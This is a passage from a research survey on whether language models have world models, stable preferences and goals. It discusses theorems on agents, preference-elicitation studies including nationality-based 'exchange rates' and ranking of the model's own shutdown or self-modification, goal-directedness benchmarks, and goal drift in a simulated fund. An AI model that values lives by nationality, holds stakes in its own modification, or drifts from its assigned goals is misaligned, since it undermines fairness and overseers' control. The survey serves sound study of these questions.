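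$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

A goal of ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt has two sub-goals (go to the door and push it, then get the right result) and the button adds one. For our door, the bound on the error is 0.14 for a perfect robot and 0.20 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. With a thousand attempts, the error is at most 0.02 even for the less competent robot. So a system that often fails must still have learned an accurate model if it does reasonably well on very long goals compared with the best possible performance.

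This doesn't hold for a system whose goals concern only the next step. Such a system can perform perfectly by choosing the action most likely to work, without an estimate of how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from its policy.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on trained systems in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The systems failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the systems learned to achieve deeper goals.

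This theorem is less relevant to Ward's adaptation criterion than the one about changed environments, because it changes the goals and keeps the environment the same. Adapting to a changed environment also requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If a warning light and a fault always change together, a robot can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody disconnects the light.

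### How well the assumptions fit language models

Some of the assumptions are easy to meet. We can tell a language model in a prompt what has changed or which goal to pursue, and we can offer it a choice of bets. The procedure uses only the model's choices, so we could try it on a model whose weights are secret.

The assumptions about the environment fit less well. Our van buyer's negotiator can't see the lowest price the owner would accept. Prices also change over time. If the owner sells the van to somebody else, the negotiator can't return to an earlier state and try again.

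Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, removed several of the assumptions. Nayebi's theorems allow partly random policies, which most language models have. They also require low regret only on average over a set of tests, not on every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also relaxes some of the assumptions.

Nayebi proved that when part of the environment is hidden, a competent system needs memory that works somewhat like belief. Suppose the latest email is the same in two negotiations, but in one the owner admitted earlier that the clutch slips. An inspection would find a fault with probability 0.8 in that negotiation and 0.2 in the other. A negotiator that remembers the admission can bet correctly on the inspection 80% of the time. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, so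 it wins half the time on average. A negotiator with low enough regret on such bets must therefore have a memory that reflects the admission.

This applies only to distinctions that the tests cover. If no test depended on the clutch, the negotiator could forget it and still do just as well. Even perfect performance on simple bets may show only whether the system treats an event as more or less likely than not. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the system choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies the odds.

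Competence is the hardest assumption to check. AI agents now complete long software tasks, the kind of ability the theorem about goals concerns, but a success rate on such tasks isn't a bound on regret. We would need to know how well the best possible system would have done, and the tasks would have to depend on the probabilities we want to recover. A system could score highly on programming tasks despite poor knowledge of how often a particular command fails. Failure on the bets wouldn't show that a system lacks a world model, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, a system can have one and still plan badly.

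Engineers have treated the theorem partly as a reason to build better world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general agents need a world model, but argues that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on their policies. It trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. Training such a model is consistent with the theorem, because current agents may not be general enough for the theorem to apply, and even if one can in principle recover a world model from an agent's policy, that model may still be hard to use.

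### Predicting choices in a new environment

If a system's beliefs and goals explain its behaviour in one environment, we might hope to use them to predict its behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far such predictions can work. They assume that the system has a world model and always chooses what is best according to that model, and that we know its utility function. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, which means its model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observed it.

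Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, A works for half and B works for all. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. The AI therefore prefers B. Hospitals now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

The AI will not necessarily still choose B. People whose blood pressure is good without the drug may also differ from the other 60% in ways such as how much they exercise. Nobody has observed how that 60% respond to A or B once the drug has improved their blood pressure. The AI could believe that A would then work for all of them and B for none, and this belief would fit everything we have seen it do.

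Let $\Delta$ be the AI's expected utility from B minus its expected utility from A, where a successful treatment counts as 1. Write $z$ for good blood pressure, and $Y = 1$ if the treatment works. The lowest value compatible with the evidence is

$$\Delta_{\min} = P_B(z, Y=1) + P_A(z, Y=0) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4.$$

A similar calculation gives a highest value of 0.8. Because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, we can't rule out either treatment. If 80% of the patients had started with good blood pressure, and the treatments had worked equally well for them, the lowest value would be $0.8 + 0.4 - 1 = 0.2$, and we could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

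Observing the system in more environments can narrow the range, provided the system is grounded in those environments too. Bellot and colleagues proved that if the system learns that something has changed but not how, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. This could easily happen with a language model, since a user might mention in a prompt that patients at a new hospital are different without explaining how.

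The range also widens if we are unsure of the system's goal. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own measure of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients whose treatment worked. Bellot and colleagues' lower bound on $\Delta$ then falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, we can't rule out any decision.

These limits allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange, so they are less discouraging than they may seem. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about causal structure can tighten predictions. We probably rely on such assumptions when we predict what other people will do in new situations, since we take for granted that they understand ordinary causes much as we do. It is less clear how far we can assume this about a language model.

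### From adaptation to beliefs and goals

Suppose a system has low regret after every relevant change to its environment. An observer who knows the environment and the system's utility function can work out the best decision in each case and predict that the system will do nearly as well. So it is useful to describe the system as wanting high utility and knowing how its environment works. This supports Ward's argument, although the prediction follows directly from the system's competence. The theorem also shows that the system's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the causal model.

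But the theorems assume that the goal is already known. We can recover the kitchen from the mouse's choices only if we know exactly what the mouse wants. Suppose it also dislikes the right-hand side, and goes there only if the chance of finding cheese is above 60%. A switch at $q = 0.625$ would then mean that $p$ is 0.96 instead of 0.8.

A system can also satisfy the theorems without using a world model. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the system plans with it, and they make no deeper claims about what the system knows. A machine like Block's could store the best decision for every possible change to the kitchen. We could recover the causal network from its table, even though the machine only looks up answers. An interpretationist can accept that this machine has beliefs about the kitchen, but a representationalist will want evidence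 that something inside it represents the cook.

The theorems also can't recover some beliefs. Nayebi points out that even perfect knowledge of each action's effects doesn't generally determine what would have happened in a particular case if the system had acted differently. For example, the medical AI may know that each treatment works for a third of patients with poor blood pressure but have no view on whether a patient who recovered on A would also have recovered on B.

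### From beliefs and goals to adaptation

The opposite inference, from useful mental-state description to adaptation, is harder to defend. A system that pursues only immediate outcomes can be very predictable if we assume that it wants those outcomes and takes the action it believes is most likely to produce them. The result about short goals shows that such a system needs no model of the probabilities, and it may be useless at anything that takes two steps. The medical AI is a better example because, by assumption, it has beliefs and acts on them perfectly. That description explains everything the AI did in the old environment, but the AI may choose badly when patients start taking a second drug.

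One theorem holds in both directions. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) studied systems that keep something within acceptable limits, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer decides which combined states of the system and its environment are acceptable. The system is a *good regulator* if, from some set of starting states, the combined state stays acceptable forever.

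The observer can then attribute beliefs to the system. For instance, the observer interprets a thermostat in its "heating on" state as believing that the room is in one of the conditions that can go with that state while everything is working. For these beliefs to change consistently, the system may forget information after each action and reading, but it may not rule out a condition that is still possible given what it believed before. Virgo and colleagues proved that a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs, with its goal satisfied in every condition it considers possible.

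This also covers a doorstop, although it sounds like the equivalence Ward wants. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer attributes a single, unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. They accept that the doorstop's beliefs are trivial and that the interpretation may not be worth taking seriously.

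The theorem therefore connects success in one environment with the *possibility* of describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals, whereas Ward's criteria require success in many environments and a description that is useful. To get from the theorem to Ward's criteria, we would need a measure of how much a system's attributed beliefs depend on what happens to it. Virgo and colleagues think there is much more to say about this, but they don't propose a measure.

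The two criteria would still not be equivalent if we required the description to predict behaviour in a wide range of environments. That requirement excludes the doorstop and the medical AI as counterexamples, but not a system that is consistently wrong. Suppose Levine's pizza drone has a map in which every address is one street too far north. Its goal and false belief let us predict exactly where it will go in any city, but it will never deliver a pizza to the right house. It therefore does very well on the description criterion but has very high regret.

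A defender of Ward could reply that the drone does adapt in order to deliver pizzas, and that the criterion doesn't require it to succeed. This means judging the drone by its own map. Richens and colleagues mention a version of their theorem that uses the same standard. If a system pursues its goals competently according to its own world model, their procedure recovers that model, errors included. The two criteria are then much more compatible. But this version assumes that the system has a world model, so it can't be evidence that adaptation produces one.

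## Choice experiments on whether models have stable preferences

Theorems about predicting a system's decisions usually assume that we know the system's preferences. We don't know this for a language model, so experimenters offer it many choices and look for a ranking of the options that explains its choices. If a ranking inferred from some choices also predicts others, it is useful to describe the model as having preferences, which is part of what Ward's description criterion requires.

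### From choices to scores

Most of these experiments use *forced choice*, in which the experimenter gives a model two options, labelled A and B, and tells it to pick one. In Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025), each option described a state of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the options and asked again, because many models favour one position over the other.

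If a model picks a horse over a kayak in 17 of 20 answers, the experimenter records a probability of 0.85. After collecting many such probabilities, the experimenter looks for one score per option that reproduces them. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of an option $x$ varies from answer to answer around a mean $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and that the model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

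$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/s\big), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2.$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the horse has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$, close to what the experimenter saw.

Other researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which has a logistic curve in place of the normal one. They often report its scores in Elo points, the unit for rating chess players. If $x$ is $D$ points ahead of $y$, then

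$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

For a gap of 600 points, $10^{-1.5}$ is about 0.032 and $1/1.032$ is about 0.97, so the model should choose the higher-scoring option about 97% of the time. For a gap of 100 points, it should choose that option only 64% of the time.

A list of 500 options contains 124,750 pairs, so 500 means and 500 variances replace a separate fact about each pair. This is the kind of compression Dennett describes in "Real Patterns", provided the means and variances also predict choices on pairs that the experimenter left out when fitting them.

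### The claim that coherence rises with scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. They call a model's preferences coherent if it can compare any two outcomes and its preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring a horse to a kayak, a kayak to a parrot and a parrot to a horse. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

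The utilities also helped predict models' answers to some other kinds of question. For example, the researchers asked models which painting they would save from a museum fire, without listing any options. On questions like this, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility a model assigned to $N$ lives in a given country, then used the curves to calculate *exchange rates*, the number of lives in one country that the model valued as much as one life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. The logarithm can turn moderate differences in utility into large exchange rates. If $a = 0.5$ for both countries, ten times as many lives add only $0.5 \ln 10 \approx 1.15$ to the utility, so a gap of 1.15 between the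 two countries' values of $b$ produces a tenfold exchange rate. With the variances from the example above, a model with that gap would still choose one American life over one Japanese life 13% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on superficial details by translating the questions, adding typos, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. They concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models grow.

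### Better and worse versions of the same option

We may learn little from a ranking of a fixed list about options that aren't on it. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each one into a ladder of seven small steps from worse to better. One of their illustrations is a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent. They kept 100 ladders after using another model, GPT-5.5, to check that the steps were in the right order.

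They then compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. Suppose one of these statements is "You receive a kayak". As the generator improves, a model with coherent preferences should choose the generator over the kayak at least as often as before. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers a decent generator to the kayak, the kayak to an excellent generator, and an excellent generator to a decent one.

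Each pair of a ladder and an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which passes the test if it never falls. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
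| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models much more than it affected Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it, so the benefit may depend on how developers trained the model.

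The models could tell which version of an option was better. When Ajayi and colleagues had them choose between two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. The reversals appeared when the models compared those steps with something outside that ladder.

A curve fails this test if it dips even slightly. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve that climbs from 0.10 to 0.90 but slips from 0.50 to 0.48 on the way, a dip that would hardly affect predictions of the model's choices. But a completely flat curve passes. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed, but a statistical test found a reliable upward trend in only 58.0%. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without clear evidence that the quality of the option mattered. Some flat curves are sensible, since no improvement to a generator should make it more attractive than the end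 of a famine, but they are weak evidence of stable preferences.

Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. They measured how often it gave a higher probability to a trial in which the AI model chose the ladder option than to one in which it didn't. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps of the ladders. An option's quality therefore helps to predict choices, even in AI models that often break the ordering. I think this predictive success matters more for the description criterion than the number of perfect curves, because a useful description can have exceptions. However, the statistical model had already seen the ladders and statements that were combined in the held-out comparisons, so the result doesn't show that we could predict choices between entirely new outcomes.

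### The same options within different tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the options the same and varied the task. Five models had to choose between A and B while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and the researchers collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

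In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better vibes and which is more democratic. For each trait, the researchers tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of 60 tests (37%) showed a significant difference. When the researchers instead paraphrased the prompts, the figure was 10%. When they changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, it was 5%, about what one would expect by chance.

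A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and the shutdown of the model itself. The broad ordering held across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Outcomes close to each other in the ranking changed places, while saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt.

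Exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any of the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. A model that values one outcome twice as much as another when writing an essay might value it nearly five times as much when writing a Reddit post. Rates in a typical pair of contexts differed by a factor of only about 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, each measured from "no change", so their results are not directly comparable with the figure of ten American lives for GPT-4o.

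Some of the changes affect conclusions about safety. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other three contexts. A researcher who tested only one context could report an alarming preference or no sign of it, depending on which one they chose.

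Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its estimate of what the user would want to write. A ghostwriter who works for a politician in the morning and a teenage blogger in the afternoon will make different choices without changing their own views. If chatbots play roles, we would expect something similar from a model. Removing the task doesn't solve the problem, because the rankings from prompts without a task differed from the others more than the rankings from any context except Reddit. We therefore can't assume that these prompts show what the model "really" prefers.

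### Choosing a task and then doing it

In these experiments, a model's answers have no consequences for it. Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which they show by what they choose when something is at stake. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the principles that models endorse with their decisions in concrete scenarios. But Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model that says what it would do with a runaway trolley isn't facing a real choice either. They had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out.

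In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The researchers also let models write about anything, then created questions that would prompt similar essays, and called these "leisure" questions. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, followed by requests to explain concepts and solve technical problems. All the models tended to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgments. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically over 600 Elo points. The median correlation between two models' rankings of the categories was 0.79.

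A second experiment offered professional tasks from nine industries. The models generally preferred scientific and technical work to real estate, but agreed with each other less, with a median correlation of 0.53. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money, without telling the models in advance.

In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference remained among tasks that needed equally long answers, so a preference for writing less doesn't fully explain it. The difference was larger in more capable models.

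We don't know whether a model loses anything by choosing a dull task such as sorting a list, as an employee would. But Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to mean a stable disposition to choose certain things, so their results don't depend on this. They argue that many of these preferences are hard to explain by what developers rewarded in training. For the description criterion, the origin of a preference matters less than whether it predicts anything.

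Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. In the experiment with questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that depended most on the order of the options. For professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That seems reasonable if the question is whether a model's choices fit together. The results are less convincing as evidence that capable models have more coherent preferences about the tasks themselves, since part of the trend arises because the order of the options affects weaker models more.

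### Position bias

A model has a *position bias* if it tends to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what the options are. Wang and colleagues measured it by adding a constant $\alpha$ to the gap between the scores:

$$P(\text{first option}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(D+\alpha)/400}},$$

where $D$ is the number of Elo points by which the first option is ahead. A positive $\alpha$ favours the first option and a negative one favours the second. On professional tasks, the average size of the bias was 417 points for models that answered without reasoning and 101 points for those that could reason first. The direction can also depend on the material. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards the second of two questions but the first of two professional tasks.

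Suppose a model prefers one professional task to another by 600 points, and each task comes first half the time. We can predict its choice from either its preference or its position bias. The table shows how often each prediction would be right, given the biases that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Model | Position bias | Predicting from the preference | Predicting from the position |
|---|---|---|---|
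| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 points towards the first | 97% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 639 points towards the second | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 964 points towards the first | 55% | 95% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the position is a far better guide than a preference that would decide 97% of choices in an unbiased model.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick a letter. When GPT-4o chose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the amount to \$10,000 and the car when they lowered it to \$1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a probability of one half for each option. In many models, averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

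This improvement doesn't show that the models were indifferent, because averaging would also help if position biased every choice. On either interpretation, the order decides the choice when two options are close, but the interpretations differ on how close the options have to be. GPT-4o's behaviour with the car looks like ordinary indifference, but a position bias that outweighs a gap of 600 points does not.

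A more direct check is possible when we can see a model's output probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a model that is indifferent and has no position bias should give each of the two labels half of the probability. A model that puts almost all the probability on "A" in both orders of the options fails this check, even if its answers look balanced on average.

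Position bias can also look like indecision. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered the small model Qwen3-4B a choice between \$20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of between one and five years, which only the smaller sum could meet, the model still picked the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Its choices mostly followed the position of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. Without a deadline, its preference was stable when the researchers swapped the order, so a model can pass a check for position bias on one kind of question and fail it on another.

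Leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the option that met the deadline 95–100% of the time. Some smaller Claude models did too, but apparently by following a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

### Whether preferences carry over to other behaviour

The apparent gap between stated and revealed preferences depends partly on which answers an experimenter allows. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when models could decline to choose in abstract questions about values, their answers matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better, because weak preferences dropped out. When models could decline in the scenarios, many kept answering that it depends or that they had no preference, and the correlation between stated and revealed preferences fell to around zero or below. Forced choice can therefore produce a ranking from a model that would decline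 to give one if it could.

Games provide another test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict the final round of several games, where there is no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself received.

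*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a more severe failure, in an experiment that offered models the outcomes they preferred as a reward for good work. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked sometimes high and sometimes low in that model's own preferences. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer.

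Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged effort. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it in other settings. Other explanations for the result are possible. A model might not believe in the sponsor, or might already be writing as well as it thinks the user wants. In three of the four kinds of outcome, even the low-ranked rewards were lives saved, so a model that cared about lives in general had a reason to work hard for any of them. The stated consequences did have some effect. When the sponsor promised something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done when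 the prompt promised nothing. This may reflect training against helping with harmful projects rather than a preference about the outcome.

The experiment still weakens the case for describing these models as *wanting* the outcomes they rank highly. We normally expect people who want something to choose it when asked and to work harder for it. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, describing the models this way predicted what they chose but not how hard they worked.

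### Which kind of stability matters

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models, as did Wang and colleagues. Ajayi and colleagues, however, found no steady gain with size. Of the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested, the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the preferences that changed most between contexts. These results are compatible because the studies measured different properties.

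Avoiding cycles on a fixed list is the easiest form of consistency to achieve, especially if the options are far apart. If three options are spaced 600 Elo points apart and a model chooses between them with the probabilities those scores imply, it will produce a cycle about once in 500 attempts. With 100-point spacing, it will do so about a fifth of the time. A list that includes both an asteroid strike and receiving a kayak contains many widely spaced sets of three, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. Close spacing can't explain all of the reversals, because Ajayi and colleagues' models usually gave nearly the same answer every time they saw a pair. Size may also be a poor guide to capability in recent models, since developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

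The description criterion mainly requires preferences that generalise to choices we haven't yet seen. A machine like Block's could store an answer for every pair from a list of 500 outcomes, with no cycles, and still have no answer for any pair that included a 501st. A few cycles make a description only slightly less useful if it still predicts most new choices correctly. Ajayi and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing what the criterion requires, although it varied outcomes in only one respect at a time.

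Stability across contexts matters less for this criterion, because we can include the context in the description. Many people prefer coffee at breakfast and beer in the evening, and their choices are easy to predict if we know the time. Trhlik and colleagues' 50 outcomes form 1,225 pairs, or 6,125 across the five contexts. Giving each outcome a separate utility in each context takes only 250 numbers. But we can't predict what the model will choose in a sixth context without testing it there.

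Ward's adaptation criterion is harder to satisfy in this way because it requires coherent goals across a range of environments. A model whose preferences are predictable within every task but differ between tasks could do well on the description criterion and badly on the adaptation criterion. Someone who thinks the two criteria are equivalent could again appeal to a single goal of pleasing the user, but someone would have to use that goal to predict the model's choices in a new kind of task before seeing them.

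A fair test of any preference should also compare it with simpler ways to predict the same choices. The experimenter could hold out some options and contexts entirely, then predict the choices involving them from surface features such as order, length and wording, from the supposed preferences, and from both together. The most informative result is how much adding the preferences improves on predictions from surface features alone. We can measure this improvement in bits, as with MEG, with a maximum of one bit for a choice between two options. In the example of the 600-point preference, knowing the preference as well as the position improves prediction by a further 0.80 bits per choice for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.06 bits for Llama 3.3 70B.

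Order is the easiest surface feature to control, because an experimenter can swap the options, but wording is harder. In Wang and colleagues' study, a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the Quora questions, so a model that chose the leisure questions might have been responding to their topics or only to their phrasing. An experimenter could test this by having the same writer rephrase both sets, or by asking about the same abstract topics in the words of real Quora users, and then checking which questions the models still choose.

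## Task experiments on pursuing a goal as the environment changes

We can test for adaptation by giving a language model a goal, changing its environment, and seeing whether it still reaches the goal. Success would be some evidence of adaptation, but failure is harder to interpret, because it would count against the model's having the goal only if it came from a lack of effort. If our van buyer's negotiator pays £9,000 for a van it could have had for £8,000, it may not be trying very hard to save money, or it may be trying hard but be bad at haggling.

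### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's score on a task, $R_0$ is the score from random actions, and $R_c$ is the score of a system that has the same abilities and uses them fully.

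Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, which are 10, 9.2, 7, 6 and 5.3 cm tall. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. The best tower is 19.2 cm, but the model measures blocks imperfectly, so it would average 19 cm at full effort. If it actually averages 18 cm, its goal-directedness is $(18-15)/(19-15) = 0.75$. A model that measured less accurately and could average only 18 cm at full effort would score 1 for the same result. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is not adjusted for ability in this way.

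Everitt and colleagues estimated $R_c$ for the tower task as follows:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, with no other task to do, and record its errors over many attempts.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks from a tower-building run, and add errors drawn at random from that record.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note the true height of the tower they make.
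4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

The experiments used four tasks with three to five blocks each. In *information gathering*, the model builds the tallest two-block tower, and each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. In *cognitive effort*, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible. In *plan and execute*, it also has to build those towers, but each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The *combined* task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

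The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Relative to their abilities, both did very well on the plan-and-execute task, despite the random actions and Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o built a requested set of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, so its goal-directedness was lower.

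Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and four of the readings were between 9.65 and 11.32 cm. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, so these readings could not reliably show which blocks were tallest. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Everitt and colleagues checked whether models get worse as their input gets longer, and found that this didn't explain the drop.

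They also varied the encouragement they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash on the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

A low score shows a lack of effort only if the model knows how the steps fit together. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that aims both to build a tall tower and to finish quickly would score below 1 even if it balanced the two aims perfectly. So the score measures how far the stated goal guides a model's behaviour, and a model with a low score may still have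 other coherent goals.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

These eight models are long out of date. Studies of newer ones have mostly addressed the related question of whether an agent gets the information it needs and then acts on it.

*ACCORD* (2026) examined failures of an agent built on GPT-5-mini in two test environments, one with household tasks described in text and one with simulated apps. In 8 of 30 failures in the household environment and 11 of 30 in the apps, the agent had acted before getting information it needed. In some runs, it did the part of the task that needed only functions it had already seen, and never checked whether the rest required others. This looks a lot like measuring each block once. However, the sample contained only failures from one small model, so it can't be used to estimate how often newer agents act without the information they need.

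In other cases the agent had the information and didn't use it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that this failure was the main source of error for every strong system in its benchmark, including a model that reasons before it acts. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in grid worlds drawn as text and found that the models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also combines behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the network.

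These agents may fail for reasons other than caring too little about their goals. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, the causes varied between systems and situations. Some agents failed to combine facts that they had read correctly, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next step. Combining facts is a separate ability, and a model can answer every part of a question correctly but get the whole question wrong. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, such a failure would count as a lack of goal-directedness unless the experimenter tested that ability separately.

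### Whether a goal lasts

A model may pursue a goal well for a few steps and then lose it over a long task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this *goal drift*. The researchers put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. News articles and emails then pushed the models towards the other goal without directly ordering them to change. Following Dennett, the researchers judged the models' goals by their trades and made no claims about what was happening inside the models.

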